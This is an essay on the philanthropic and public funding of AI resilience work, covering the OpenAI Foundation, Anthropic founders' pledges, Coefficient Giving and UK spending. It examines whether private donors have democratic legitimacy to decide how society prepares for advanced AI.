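# Who May Decide How Society Prepares for Advanced AI: Private Money, Democratic Legitimacy and Public Representatives

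## Who pays to prepare society for advanced AI, and who decides

Preparing society for advanced AI means building the defences, institutions and knowledge that let people prevent, withstand and recover from harm caused by or with AI. This capacity is usually called AI resilience. Some of the work involves AI systems themselves, such as testing a model independently of the company that made it. Much of it is more like public health or civil defence, such as detecting an unfamiliar virus early or cleaning indoor air so that fewer people catch it.

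Governments pay for some of the work of preparing society for advanced AI. AI companies, their foundations and people who became rich from AI pay for a growing part of it, and have promised far more. The public lives with the results but did not choose the people who decide how this private money is spent. Whether that is a problem, and how to fix it, depends partly on who these funders are and how they make grants.

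### What the work consists of

The richest of the new funders is the OpenAI Foundation, the nonprofit that controls the company behind ChatGPT. *Resilience in the age of AI*, a June 2026 essay by Wojciech Zaremba, the OpenAI co-founder who runs the Foundation's resilience programme, names four areas of work.

One is biological threats. AI could lower the skill a person needs to design a dangerous pathogen. Nobody can know in advance which pathogen that will be, so Zaremba favours defences that work against any of them: making expertise, equipment and materials harder for malicious people to get, detecting new outbreaks sooner, and having protective equipment, air cleaning and medicines ready. In cyber defence, the Foundation wants to help organisations that matter to society but cannot spend as much on security as large companies. On model safety, it would support independent evaluators of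 AI systems and research on alignment, which means getting such systems to do what people intend. For young people, it plans to start with independent research on how AI affects learning and development.

The list has already changed once. In March, Bret Taylor listed three initial areas in *Update on the OpenAI Foundation*, without cyber defence. Taylor chairs the boards of both the Foundation and the company. Neither he nor Zaremba describes asking outsiders which dangers should come first, although Taylor reports talks with unions, small business owners and economists about a separate programme on jobs.

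Zaremba bases his case for the whole effort on how societies made fire and electricity safe by building protections around them. His examples include fire departments, building codes, the testing body Underwriters Laboratories and public investment in electricity for places the market had not served. The examples are persuasive, but they differ in how far the public controls them. City governments run fire departments and enforce building codes, and residents can vote those governments out, but nobody outside the Foundation has a vote on its programme.

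### Promises and payments

OpenAI restructured in October 2025 into a public benefit corporation, a for-profit company with a stated public purpose. Its nonprofit, the OpenAI Foundation, received a 26 per cent stake, which Observer's *Bret Taylor Leads OpenAI Foundation’s $1B Drive for A.I. Safety and Health* (2026) valued at around $130 billion. Slashdot's *OpenAI's Nonprofit Becomes Largest US Charity, With $167 Billion* (2026), quoting the New York Times, reports that a later tax filing put the Foundation's holdings at about $167 billion at the end of 2025, made up of $140.2 billion in equity and rights to another $26.8 billion in shares. The Foundation had begun that year with about $14 million. Nearly all of its holdings are in OpenAI, and it cannot spend them until it finds a way to turn shares into cash.

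In October 2025 the Foundation committed $25 billion to curing diseases and AI resilience together, but it did not publish how it would divide the money or give a timetable beyond "the years ahead". In March 2026 Taylor said it expected to invest at least $1 billion over the next year across life sciences, jobs, resilience and community programmes. Part of that $1 billion counts towards the $25 billion. Resilience accounts for a modest share so far. In June Zaremba wrote that his programme was working to finalise more than $130 million in grants, and Inside Philanthropy's *12 People to Know at the OpenAI Foundation* (2026), an article written with AI assistance, noted that the money had not yet gone out.

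Payments have been much smaller, though they are rising. The nonprofit disbursed about $7.6 million in 2024, Observer reports, including $1 million for an AI safety fund and $950,000 for alignment research at Berkeley. In 2025 it awarded about $41 million, of which $40.5 million went to community organisations, leaving almost nothing for resilience. That is about 25 cents for every thousand dollars of year-end assets. The comparison is a little unfair, because the foundation received its stake only in the last months of the year, but it also shows how much discretion the board has over timing. US law requires private foundations to distribute roughly 5 per cent of their assets a year, which here would exceed $8 billion, but the OpenAI Foundation is not legally a private foundation.

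The most recent figure is also the least certain. TMTPost's *OpenAI非营利基金会资产达1670亿美元，成为美国资产规模最大的慈善机构*, a Chinese news brief of 4 December 2026, reports that the Foundation approved $1 billion in grant commitments over the previous eight months and paid out several hundred million. The brief attributes this to the tax filing, but that filing ends in December 2025 and cannot cover those months. The figure more likely comes from a statement by the Foundation. If it is right, the Foundation has approved about as much as Taylor forecast and paid out much less. Most of the large grants announced by name have gone to health. The largest by September, according to Entrevue's *OpenAI finance la constitution de bases de données médicales*, was $100 million to the Common Health Coalition, which works on access to hepatitis C treatment.

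At Anthropic, the rival company that makes the Claude models, the promised money belongs to individuals. All seven co-founders have pledged to give away 80 per cent of their wealth. In March 2026 Transformer's *Anthropic employees say they’ll give away billions. Where will it go?* put the combined pledge at about $37.8 billion, assuming a company valuation of $380 billion and a stake of about 1.8 per cent for each founder. The sum changes with the valuation, and Transformer notes that the windfall might never arrive. The pledge also covers all the founders' giving, so a large share may go to causes other than AI, such as malaria nets.

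If the money does arrive, many of the donors may let advisers choose the projects, so new donors can enter the field while the number of people making those choices hardly grows. Coefficient Giving, known until November 2025 as Open Philanthropy, was set up to give away the Facebook fortune of Dustin Moskovitz and Cari Tuna. It now also runs pooled funds and invites donors with more than $250,000 to join them. Coefficient has conceded that it holds "a concentrated share" of philanthropic funding for AI safety, and has urged other funders to correct its blind spots. Transformer, whose main funder is Coefficient, quotes this admission but gives no percentage, so the size of the share is unclear.

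Other private funders give smaller amounts. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of leading AI developers, reports more than $5 million in grants to 11 recipients in its *Announcement of New AI Safety Fund Grantees*, including a Caltech project that uses AI to detect biological threats. The Hewlett Foundation, built on an older computing fortune, gave $3.4 million to test whether AI scores on biology benchmarks track results in a real laboratory, according to the UVA School of Data Science's *Hewlett Foundation Awards $3.4M to Study AI and Biosecurity Risks*.

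Some of the largest announced sums are subsidised services rather than cash. The Straits Times' *OpenAI commits US$1 billion to cyberdefence effort amid AI safety scrutiny* (2026) describes a commitment the company made in September, separate from the Foundation's plan to give away a similar amount. Exame's *OpenAI acelera busca por falhas, mas correções viram gargalo da defesa* (2026) explains that the commitment gives essential services and poorly resourced organisations six months of subsidised access to OpenAI's tools. The stated value of such access depends on the prices the seller sets.

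Britain offers the clearest comparison with public spending. In October 2026 the government put £100 million into a new AI biosecurity laboratory, and OpenAI and Anthropic offered up to £200 million more in credits and access to their models, according to *UK funds £100m AI biosecurity lab with OpenAI and Anthropic* (Stan, 2026). The laboratory is part of a £165 million national initiative, Hindustan Times' *Silicon meets DNA* reports. The state's cash for this one laboratory roughly equals everything the OpenAI Foundation was preparing to grant for resilience in June. The Foundation's $25 billion promise is more than a hundred times the size of the whole British initiative, even if much of it will go to disease research. Private funders have promised far more than this government, but it is not yet clear from the published figures which has delivered more cash for resilience.

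### From donor to finished project

At the start of October 2026, too little was public about the OpenAI Foundation's resilience grants for an outsider to trace one from start to finish. The latest news about the programme on the Foundation's home page was still Zaremba's June essay, which names no recipients. A smaller biosecurity grant, made in August by OpenAI the company, can be traced as far as its recipient. The route below follows the Foundation's money as far as public information allows, then follows the company's.

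The OpenAI Foundation started without a donor in the ordinary sense, because its wealth came from OpenAI's restructuring. The attorneys general of California and Delaware reviewed that restructuring, and they remain the obvious people to object if the Foundation strays from its purpose. Its purpose is to ensure that artificial general intelligence (AI with abilities as broad as a person's) benefits all of humanity, and this is broad enough to cover almost any grant. The public can read the Foundation's annual tax filing, but the press did not report the 2025 filing until December 2026.

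The board then decides what the money is for. Inside Philanthropy profiled eight directors in June: OpenAI's chief executive Sam Altman, the heads of two other technology companies, a former head of the Gates Foundation, a retired general who had led the National Security Agency, a professor of machine learning, an infrastructure financier and a corporate lawyer. All but the professor also had a vote on the company's board, an overlap that worries watchdog groups. The Foundation appoints the company's directors and can replace them at any time, so the power to remove those directors rests mostly with the directors themselves. In January The Chronicle of Philanthropy (2026) reported that leaders of other nonprofits and foundations, who have no seat on the Foundation's board, were raising concerns about its independence and accountability.

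The programme staff sit below the board. Zaremba leads on resilience and would report to an executive director, but that post was still empty in June. His essay mentions grants close to completion but no open call, selection criteria or outside reviewers. The Foundation uses a more open procedure elsewhere. According to The Chronicle of Philanthropy, more than 3,000 nonprofits applied to its community fund, which began on the recommendation of a commission OpenAI had set up. Outside advisers reviewed the applications and the board made the final choice. The OpenAI Foundation's *Supporting Communities* (2026) names all 163 recipients of the fund's second round, worth $50 million. *Public Data for Health* (Mahajan and Trefethen, 2026) gives examples of the projects that will share more than $125 million under the Foundation's science programme.

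On the record up to October, the Foundation used its most visible procedure for dance companies and local newspapers and its least visible one for pandemic defence. Some of this secrecy may be justified, because a detailed account of where a country's biological defences are weak would help an attacker. But a recipient's name and the size of its grant seldom reveal such weaknesses, and this justification does not apply to the research on children that the programme also covers.

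In August, OpenAI awarded grants to 14 projects chosen from more than 400 applications. One grant went to the Nuclear Threat Initiative, a nonprofit that works against nuclear and biological catastrophe, to study how laboratories, AI developers and biosecurity experts in different countries could share warnings about AI-related biological threats when their laws differ. Scientific American's *OpenAI funds research to try to stop AI from being used* could not establish how much the nonprofit received. The 14 grants totaled $1 million in cash, an average of about $71,000 each, and every recipient could also get up to $1 million in credits for OpenAI's models. OpenAI also framed the question the projects would address. According to its *New policy ideas for the Intelligence Age* (2026), the grants were for testing, challenging and building on policy ideas that OpenAI had published in April.

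Once it has the grant, the nonprofit makes most of the choices that shape the project, such as which experts to consult and which countries to include. Its strongest power is to decline the money before that. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, told Transformer that it takes no money from AI companies or their executives. People who would suffer in a pandemic are not parties to the grant. They can write to the company or the nonprofit, but neither has to reply.

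The biosecurity project has no results to judge yet. A cyber defence project that OpenAI runs with the security firm Trail of Bits is further along, and some of the people it affects can refuse its changes. Patch the Planet uses AI to look for flaws in open-source software, which volunteers and companies maintain for anyone to use. On 25 October its public dashboard showed 1,995 findings across 68 software projects, with 679 fixes written and 466 accepted, Exame reports. Each project's maintainers decide whether to accept a fix. Their review is needed, because Trail of Bits found that 21 of more than 130 merged changes had broken something, though it says none had weakened a security protection. The maintainers did not choose the funder or the programme, but they have more control over their own code than anyone has over the air in a public building or the design of a pandemic warning system.

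A company can also provide the money and let a public body choose what to fund. In February 2026 OpenAI gave $7.5 million to the Alignment Project, a research fund created by the UK's AI Security Institute, which is part of a government department. The gift was about a fifth of a pool that the AI Security Institute's *Funding 60 projects to advance AI alignment research* puts at £27 million. Business Today's *OpenAI commits $7.5 million to independent AI alignment research fund* quotes the company's assurance that its money would not influence the selection. OpenAI gave practical reasons for the arrangement, namely that the Institute already ran a grantmaking process and had a stock of proposals that experts had reviewed. People who object to the fund's choices can raise this through Parliament, where a minister answers for the department. But the donor gives up control, and companies have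 so far done this with small sums.

### Legitimacy, accountability and representation

Critics can call a board like the Foundation's illegitimate, unaccountable or unrepresentative. These are separate complaints, and a remedy for one may not address the others.

Democratic legitimacy is the right to decide for others that comes from their authorisation, their equal say, or procedures they can contest. A British minister who funds a biosecurity laboratory can cite an election as the source of that right. Because the public does not elect foundation directors, they have to rely on a procedure that people can challenge or argue that the decision does not require democratic legitimacy.

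Accountability is a duty to explain decisions to someone who can question them and impose consequences. Publishing a list of grants is not enough, because it gives readers no power to act on what they learn. The directors of OpenAI the company are accountable to the Foundation, which can dismiss them. The Foundation's directors have to satisfy the attorneys general that they are keeping to its charitable purpose, but nobody outside the Foundation can remove them for choosing a poor pandemic project in good faith.

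Representation means acting for people who are absent from a decision, so that their interests and judgements count in it. In the proposal to put a public representative inside each private project, the term means a person placed there to speak for the public, with defined access and powers. Working for the government does not by itself make someone a representative. In September the OpenAI Foundation appointed Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher who advises the US government's centre for AI standards, to its board for his expertise and independence of mind. He will recuse himself from the centre's work involving OpenAI. He may well serve the public better than an elected politician would, but no one has asked him to speak for the public, and the public has no means of correcting him if he misjudges what it wants.

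People often confuse three further questions: whether a gift is lawful, whether its outcome is good, and whether the decision was authorised. Suppose a foundation pays a nonprofit to test a city's sewage for unfamiliar viruses. The gift is lawful if both sides obey charity and tax law. The outcome is good if the testing catches an outbreak in time to save lives. The decision is authorised if the residents, or a council they elected, agreed to it. If the nonprofit arranges the testing privately with the sewage company, breaks no law and saves a thousand people, the gift is lawful and the outcome good, but neither the residents nor the council authorised the testing. If the council approves the testing after public hearings and the tests miss the virus, the decision is authorised but the outcome is bad. A council could also approve testing that works and discover later that the foundation's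 own rules forbade the gift. Pointing to the lives saved by the private arrangement does not answer a critic who asks who agreed to it, though the critic would need a further argument to show that the testing should stop.

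## The case that private donors lack the authority to decide

Some critics hold that a foundation has no right to arrange virus testing in a city's sewage on its own, however many lives the testing saves. In outline, their argument runs:

1. Choices about how to prepare society for advanced AI settle which risks the public bears.
2. Choices that settle which risks the public bears need the public's authorisation.
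3. Wealth does not give a donor that authorisation.
4. Private donors therefore lack the authority to make these choices, even when they choose well.

The steps of this argument combine the work of several writers, who disagree about why authorisation matters. Even if wealth does not confer authority, a donor could get it from another source, such as a city council vote, so the conclusion holds only for donors who have no such source. The argument applies to a foundation board that picks its own pandemic projects, but not to OpenAI's gift to the British government's alignment fund, because a public body chose the fund's projects.

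### Who defines the danger

Carla Zoe Cremer and Luke Kemp worked at research centres on catastrophic risk in Oxford and Cambridge when they first posted their critique of the field (Cremer and Kemp, 2021). The later version, *Democratising Risk* (Cremer and Kemp, 2024), argues that a small and rather uniform group has defined which catastrophes matter and has built its own values into the definition.

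Cremer and Kemp criticise what they call the techno-utopian approach to existential risk, which combines three beliefs. Transhumanists see value in humans becoming enhanced beings or being replaced by them. Total utilitarians want the largest possible sum of wellbeing, however many people it is spread across. Strong longtermists think that effects on the far future should often decide what people do now. The philosopher Nick Bostrom drew on these ideas when he defined an existential catastrophe to include a permanent failure to reach "technological maturity". Cremer and Kemp point out that, on this definition, a humanity that lived sustainably and fairly for a billion years without major technical progress would have suffered an existential catastrophe, as it would have if a nuclear war had killed everyone.

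The definition affects what its users recommend. People who hope for a transhuman future will see slower technological development as a danger, while others will see it as protection. Cremer and Kemp cite Toby Ord's book *The Precipice*, which ranks AI as the largest contributor to existential risk this century but favours research on safe general AI over delaying or stopping development. They also note that by December 2021 Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving) had granted $196 million for potential risks from AI and $99 million for biosecurity, and that several wealthy donors to the field also held advisory posts in it.

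Cremer and Kemp have better evidence that the field is narrow than that the public would choose differently. The survey they use to describe transhumanists, from 2007, covered 760 members of one association, 90 per cent of them men. Another survey found that 23.6 per cent of philosophers were consequentialists, a category that includes utilitarians and others. Neither survey measured what the public wants protection from. Cremer and Kemp report that the few studies of lay opinion show some overlap with expert opinion, depending on how researchers worded the question. They also accept that most moral views treat human extinction as bad. A person can reject every techno-utopian belief and still want hospitals to have secure computers and protective masks. The critique is stronger when applied to how donors divide their money, for example between engineered pandemics and job losses, or between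 making AI safer and campaigning to slow it down.

For most grants, it is too strong to say that a donor who divides money in this way settles which risks the public bears. *A critical look at risk assessments for global catastrophes*, a 2000 paper on physics experiments, made a similar complaint about laboratories. The people in charge of experimental facilities chose which scientists to consult, and those scientists used their personal criteria to decide how much risk of catastrophe was acceptable. But a laboratory that runs a dangerous experiment exposes everyone to the danger, whereas a donor who ignores a danger leaves people as exposed as before, and a government can still pay for whatever the donor passed over.

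The premise is more accurate when donors build a whole field before the public has discussed it. *Can Philanthropy Save Public Science?*, a 2026 essay from CSPO, a science policy centre at Arizona State University, contrasts two efforts to speed up a technology. In the American programme to develop Covid vaccines, the government defined the purpose and bought the product, and private firms worked within that plan. For carbon removal, networks of donors, technology firms and private buyers created the demand and set the quality standards before any public decision about how much carbon removal should matter compared with cutting emissions.

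Pandemic defence looks more like the vaccine case, since governments recognised the danger long ago, while AI safety research looks more like carbon removal. In *The AI Extreme Risk Mitigation Philanthropic Sector*, Campos and Schiff describe how donors paid for the field's online courses, training programmes and research groups when universities offered no established route into it. Open Philanthropy, the main grantmaker, had given about $330 million by 2023. Early researchers also framed the danger chiefly as a technical problem, which left ordinary people with little to contribute.

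A project can also create a danger of its own, as research on deadly viruses might. In such cases the premise needs little argument, and the ethics of imposing risk on other people applies.

### Why the public should have to agree

The political philosopher Ted Lechterman (2022) argues in *The Tyranny of Generosity and How we Can Tame it*, an introduction to his book, that democracy requires people to decide public matters together and on equal terms, whereas philanthropy lets some people decide them privately, on the basis of wealth. He calls the principle at stake democratic sovereignty. The political theorist Emma Saunders-Hastings, in *Response to Theodore M. Lechterman's Review of Private Virtues, Public Vices*, quotes it from his book: "to be fully legitimate, major social outcomes must issue from collectively authorized decisions".

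Lechterman accepts that donors may fund art, sport and religion, about which citizens reasonably disagree, but he thinks the public must keep control of goods that people need in order to live as free and equal citizens, such as poverty relief, basic education and police protection. He does not discuss AI resilience, but a system that warns a city of an epidemic seems close to police protection, as does military defence. He mentions that classical Athens often paid for its military campaigns with donations, an arrangement hardly any theorist would now defend. It is harder to say whether the public must also control a study of how chatbots affect homework.

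Saunders-Hastings challenges Lechterman on such cases, arguing that health care and education each include both essentials and extras, and that separating the two means settling deep disagreements about justice. Lechterman accepts this and does not put whole sectors off limits to donors. He would judge each service by how it affects people's basic rights. Applied to AI, this approach does not support requiring public authorisation for "resilience" as a whole. It would probably require authorisation for a city's basic epidemic warning system but not for better air filters in a private office.

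Saunders-Hastings objects to donors' power for a different reason. According to Lechterman's review of *Private Virtues, Public Vices*, she values democracy because it lets people deal with one another as social and political equals, and donors can damage that relationship when they take control of matters of common concern. A council vote would be enough if the only problem were that nobody had authorised the sewage testing, but it may not fix an unequal relationship, because a council that relies on the foundation for half its health projects cannot realistically refuse.

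Cremer and Kemp offer a third reason, that democratic procedures produce better decisions. They cite work by Lu Hong and Scott Page showing that a diverse group of problem-solvers can outperform a more uniform group whose members are individually more accurate. They add that democracies prevent famines and tend to avoid wars. But the findings about famine and war concern whole states with elections, so they provide little evidence about whether a panel of citizens would pick better biosecurity grants than a panel of virologists. This reason also does little to support the claim that donors lack authority even when they choose well. If public agreement matters because it improves decisions, there is less to object to when a donor decides well without it. That claim has to rest on Lechterman's or Saunders-Hastings's reason.

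Saunders-Hastings and Lechterman both have to account for the flaws of actual governments. Saunders-Hastings writes that limiting donors makes sense if public institutions respond to citizens better than donors do, which is doubtful in many countries. She asks how just and democratic those institutions must be before they can claim a monopoly over essential goods. Lechterman replies that when private actors operate in place of a government, they take on some of its democratic duties. They can meet those duties by giving the people they affect real opportunities for input and oversight, and they should treat their role as temporary. This is a large concession, because it lets a donor act without prior authorisation if it accepts these obligations.

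### Ownership and expertise

Donors may reply that they are not governing, and that people need no authority to give away what they own. Lechterman answers that the law decides what people own and how they may give it, and that most governments subsidize gifts through the tax system. The public therefore sets the rules for giving and can change them. This is enough to show that the state may regulate large gifts, but not that a donor who follows today's rules wrongs anyone.

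Rob Reich, the political theorist who wrote *Just Giving* (2018), objects to the foundation, the legal form that large donors favour. McKey (2025), in *A New Age of Trillionaire Philanthropy Is Coming. Democracies Should Be Wary*, quotes him calling foundations "perhaps the most unaccountable, nontransparent, peculiar institutional form we have in a democratic society". A politician who fails can lose votes and a company that fails can lose customers, but a foundation whose pandemic programme fails keeps its endowment and can continue indefinitely. Reich still defends foundations for what they can do for a democracy, but he thinks their accountability problem is real.

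Americans once argued openly about whether to allow private foundations. When John D. Rockefeller asked Congress to charter his foundation in 1910, policymakers and civic leaders feared that so much concentrated private power would undermine democracy. He failed in Congress and obtained a charter from New York state instead. A charter allows a foundation to exist, but it does not amount to public agreement to everything the foundation later does. The same is true of the attorneys general's review of OpenAI's restructuring.

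A donor might also claim that expertise gives it authority. A foundation that hires excellent virologists may well choose better than a city council, which is a strong reason for the council to listen to it. In AI safety, though, outsiders can seldom check whether a donor chooses better. Campos and Schiff point out that extreme catastrophes are rare and that an extinction could happen only once, so grantmakers get little feedback about what works. Lightcone Infrastructure, an organisation central to the field, closed a core programme over serious doubts about whether it had done good or harm. People in the field still argue about the $30 million that Open Philanthropy gave to OpenAI. Critics say the grant sped up a dangerous technology, while defenders reply that OpenAI would have found the money elsewhere and that the grant may have bought some influence over its approach to safety. A government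 ministry would face the same uncertainty, but voters could at least replace the government that appointed the minister.

### When the donor chooses well

Lechterman says that philanthropy can corrode democracy even when it has good intentions, careful strategy and impressive results (quoted in Capital Research Center, 2024). Saunders-Hastings similarly argues in the Examining Ethics podcast episode *Emma Saunders-Hastings* (2022) that it is not enough to ask whether the people who received help are better off.

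On Saunders-Hastings's account, a gift could also be wrong because it is paternalistic. Paternalism usually means overriding people's choices for their own good, and most philosophers have thought it requires some kind of force. Lechterman's review credits Saunders-Hastings with showing that even a voluntary gift can be paternalistic, and that a donor can override people's judgement about the common good as well as about their own. Suppose parents in a poor school district want more teachers, and a donor worried about pandemics will pay only for air filters. The district could refuse, but it would be foolish to. If it accepts, the children breathe cleaner air, but the donor's view of what the district needs replaces the parents'.

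Donors have long held this attitude. Andrew Carnegie's 1889 essay "The Gospel of Wealth", which McKey discusses, describes the rich man as a trustee who uses "his superior wisdom" to serve the poor. The wrong in the air filter case seems real but small, and few parents would give up the filters to avoid it. It would be more serious if the district had no other source of money and the donor made every such choice for years.

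Lechterman's complaint about philanthropy is about who makes the decision, and a generous person can easily make decisions for others without asking them. Some defenders of philanthropy think the language of such criticism is overblown, and they have a point about the word "tyranny". A review of Lechterman's book in Law & Liberty objects that generosity cannot tyrannise, because a tyrant in Aristotle's sense disregards the common interest and so cannot be generous. Beth Breeze, in *Critiquing the Critics*, observes that the titles of books attacking philanthropy have grown steadily harsher.

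### Donors who profit from the technology

Rockefeller made his money in oil, and one of his foundation's great successes was against hookworm, a parasite that had nothing to do with oil. By contrast, the fortunes of the OpenAI Foundation and of Anthropic's founders grow with AI, the technology that creates the danger they are paying to reduce.

This matters much more for some projects than for others. OpenAI's share price hardly depends on whether a sewage sensor works, but it could depend a good deal on whether an evaluator finds a dangerous flaw in a new model, or whether a campaign to pause AI development succeeds. Transformer quotes Holden Karnofsky, who co-founded Open Philanthropy and now works at Anthropic, in favour of helping companies do "more and more risk-reducing things that don't slow them down". He may be right that this is the most practical course, but it also suits people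 whose wealth is in Anthropic, and outsiders cannot easily tell which consideration carries more weight.

Müller and Spielkamp make a broader charge in *Focus Attention on Accountability for AI*, written on behalf of AlgorithmWatch, a group that investigates the effects of automated systems. They argue that extinction is a convenient worry for AI companies because it does not threaten their business today. If AI stays under control, profits continue, and if it does not, profits no longer matter. In their view, attention to discrimination, working conditions or the water that data centres use would cost the companies something now. The charge applies more to research on controlling superintelligent machines than to the OpenAI Foundation's resilience programme, which also covers cyberattacks and effects on children.

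Müller and Spielkamp also see a way for donors' money to influence policy. An Open Philanthropy fellowship placed a fellow with US senator Martin Heinrich in 2022, and Heinrich later became one of four senators leading the Senate's work on AI. This is evidence of access, but they do not show that the fellow changed what Heinrich thought or did.

In a 2022 interview with the University of Chicago Press, Saunders-Hastings said she had seen "dirty money" as mainly a moral issue until reading Douglass helped her understand its political importance. AI fortunes pose a political problem even if they aren't dirty, because groups that hope for grants from AI shareholders have a reason to soften their criticism of AI companies.

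### Watchdogs and their funders

Anthropic's own safety policy illustrates this problem. The version announced in February 2026 recommends that independent bodies review the safety claims of major AI companies, and it requires those bodies to have no financial interest in Anthropic. But a reviewer that owns no Anthropic shares could still depend on donations from people who do. Karnofsky, who led the development of that version, has acknowledged that Anthropic's employees could become a major source of donations to the nonprofits that might do the reviewing.

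The nonprofits have different policies on money from AI companies and their staff. When Transformer looked at these policies in March 2026, METR barred money from AI companies, their executives and anyone it worked with directly on major decisions about managing risk. That wording would allow gifts from ordinary employees, but METR said it was stricter in practice and had turned donations down. Epoch AI, which tracks what AI systems can do, accepted money from large AI companies. The Center for AI Safety, FAR AI and the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) had no published conflict-of-interest policies on donations from employees of leading AI companies. The Tarbell Center for AI Journalism, which publishes Transformer, accepted no donations from these companies or their staff.

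An organisation without a published policy does not necessarily take the money. Transformer thinks MIRI, for instance, is unlikely to receive much from Anthropic's shareholders because it is so critical of AI development. Transformer also cites no watchdog that softened a finding to please a donor. Donors may have more influence by leaving some groups unfunded. Campos and Schiff suspect that close ties to the industry make it harder for the field's main organisations to back work that AI companies would find hostile. Holly Elmore, who runs PauseAI US, has accused Coefficient Giving of declining to fund her group because it serves Anthropic's interests. She is not a neutral witness, and a funder could have other reasons for turning down a protest group. The Stanford philosopher Leif Wenar told Transformer that companies will struggle to resist competitive pressure without industry-wide accountability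 mechanisms. He would still be glad to see Anthropic's employees spend their money on improving AI, since it is the subject they know best.

Many of the people who build AI, fund its critics and test its safety know one another and think alike, and rules about donations do not address this second source of bias. Campos and Schiff cite critics who call AI safety a "near-monoculture". Campos and Schiff also describe how Paul Christiano, now on the OpenAI Foundation's board, led OpenAI's safety team and then founded a research centre that set up an organisation to audit AI companies. An auditor with this background might take no money from the industry and still miss what the industry misses, because both learned what to look for from the same people.

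The word is too strong, as their own chapter shows. People in the field disagree sharply about whether to pause AI development and whether companies such as Anthropic have made the world safer or more dangerous. Their agreement is mostly about which dangers deserve attention. A small community that specialises in a neglected danger may do no harm, and may do a lot of good, when other donors have different priorities. This defence weakens as the same community comes to fund most of the people who check on a single industry.

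### Whether donors should stop

The argument does not apply to all large gifts. Paying for a new opera house, for example, does not decide which risks anyone bears. Lechterman also objects more broadly that large donors to advocacy groups get more political influence than other citizens, whatever cause they support. He proposes giving every citizen a voucher to donate to a nonprofit. Anyone who wanted to give more would have to buy extra vouchers at a rising price, and groups seeking money for advocacy could not accept cash. An AI billionaire would therefore have to use vouchers, rather than a cheque, to fund an institute that campaigns on AI policy.

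CSPO's essay classifies philanthropy by its effect on government. Some philanthropy strengthens public institutions and leaves decisions with them, and some fills a temporary gap. The essay's main concern is donors who decide what the public interest is, build the means to pursue it and then use government to carry out their plans. By that measure, paying for a council's own virus laboratory is easier to defend than running a private one and sending the council the results.

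Even where the argument succeeds, it does not show that donors should stop. If the foundation withdrew from the sewage testing and the council could not afford to replace it, residents would lose their protection without gaining any say in decisions. Lechterman would not outlaw private giving for poverty or illness, because a ban could do more harm than the giving does. His position implies that donors have duties to the people they affect, including letting them question and oversee the work and helping public institutions take it over. The case for stopping is much stronger when the project could hurt people, or when a public body is ready to decide and the donor bypasses it.

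Cremer and Kemp go further, asking that citizens deliberate on proposals for reducing catastrophic risk and that the proposals wait for wider public approval. A delay of some months might be worth it for a decision about how fast to develop AI, but during an outbreak, people could catch the disease while a proposal waited for their approval.

Lechterman's demand that donors stay only temporarily may be the hardest to meet. The CSPO essay revisits its author's 1999 writing on charities in Bangladesh that stepped in during the 1970s and 1980s because the state was failing. Some of them gradually took over the state's functions, and the essay argues that the public sector never truly recovered. The essay gives no figures and acknowledges that the United States is not Bangladesh. But a foundation whose endowment grows with AI can afford to pay for a city's virus testing for decades, and each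 year it does, the council has less reason to fund the testing itself.

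## The case that private donors may act without a public mandate

Defenders of private donors mostly accept that wealth gives nobody the right to govern, but they argue that much useful work can go ahead before the public has decided anything, and that people would be worse off if it waited. Rob Reich, who calls foundations unaccountable, also wrote the best-known defence of them. He argues that because voters and customers can't punish a foundation, it can fund things that politicians and companies avoid.

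### Paying for what majorities overlook

Reich set out what he calls the pluralism argument in Boston Review in 2013. It concerns public goods, such as clean air or a well-lit harbour, which are available to everyone if they are available to anyone. Companies supply too few of them because people can benefit without paying. Governments supply some, but politicians tend to fund what the voter in the middle of the political spectrum wants. If most people want police and a few want experimental art, the police get the money. Donors have varied tastes and face no election, so they can pay for goods that only a minority values.

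AI resilience seems to fit this argument, since politicians get little credit for preventing a pandemic. Founders Pledge, which makes grants on donors' behalf, claims in *Building global resilience to AI risks* that even philanthropists have neglected resilience, because most of them try to prevent the release of dangerous AI rather than prepare for what follows. Mahajan and Trefethen make a similar case for the OpenAI Foundation's health data grants, arguing that some valuable datasets may never exist because no single institution has enough reason or money to create them. John Palfrey, president of the MacArthur Foundation, counts the range of donors' views among philanthropy's great strengths in *Future Problem-Solving* (2025).

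In AI safety, though, most of the money comes from one funder. Manifund, one of the field's smaller grantmakers, estimates in its *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* (2026) that Coefficient Giving gave $409 million in 2025. That is about 72 per cent of the total for all the listed funders. The next largest were Longview Philanthropy, which advises rich donors, with $60 million, the Survival and Flourishing Fund with $35 million, and the Swiss nonprofit Macroscopic with $30 million. Many of the figures are best guesses and some money is counted twice, but Manifund does not think this changes the overall picture.

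Even these separate funders share donors. Dustin Moskovitz, one of the two main donors behind Coefficient, is funding $29 million of the $63 million that the Survival and Flourishing Fund recommended in its main 2026 round. He is also an early backer of Lightcone Commons, a grantmaking scheme announced in July 2026. Different people choose the grants at each funder, so his money can reach projects that Coefficient's staff would turn down. But if he lost interest in AI, all three funders would have less to give.

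*Two Coefficient Givings beat one twice as big*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, compares this kind of dominance to a monopsony, a market with only one buyer. The comparison fits AI safety less well than some other causes, as the post's list of rival funders suggests. Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype who pays for the rest of the Survival and Flourishing Fund's round, wants to support speed limits and off-switches for AI, which AI companies have little reason to fund. Manifund forecasts that Coefficient's share will fall to a little over half in 2026, partly because the OpenAI Foundation will enter with $250 million. A second large funder helps groups that Coefficient has rejected, though perhaps less if they criticise OpenAI.

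Reich worries less than some critics about the size of donors, because the state usually spends far more than they do. In Boston Review's *Democratic Standards for Philanthropy*, he compares the Gates Foundation's $3 billion a year with more than $600 billion of public spending on American schools. In AI safety, a donor can be the larger spender. Caleb Watney, Coefficient's head of public policy, estimates in *A Long Sequence of Small, Correct Decisions* that about $84 million a year would pay for a US Center for AI Standards and Innovation able to carry out the government's AI plan. Coefficient gave nearly five times that amount in 2025.

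Reich concedes that the variety provided by foundations reflects the tastes of the wealthy, but he thinks it may still be better than leaving everything to government. That is a reasonable defence of funding an unpopular line of research, though it is weaker when one donor decides which lines survive.

### Trying ideas that the state may adopt

Ordinary donations from many people could supply much of this variety, so Reich puts more weight on what he calls discovery. Voters may agree on an aim, such as better schools, when nobody knows how to achieve it. Finding out requires experiments, some of which will fail. Politicians fear that voters will punish them for the failures, and companies need results soon enough to satisfy investors, but a foundation with an endowment can wait decades. In Stanford Social Innovation Review, Reich describes a foundation's project as an audition in which the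 foundation pays for the trial and the state or the market takes over what works.

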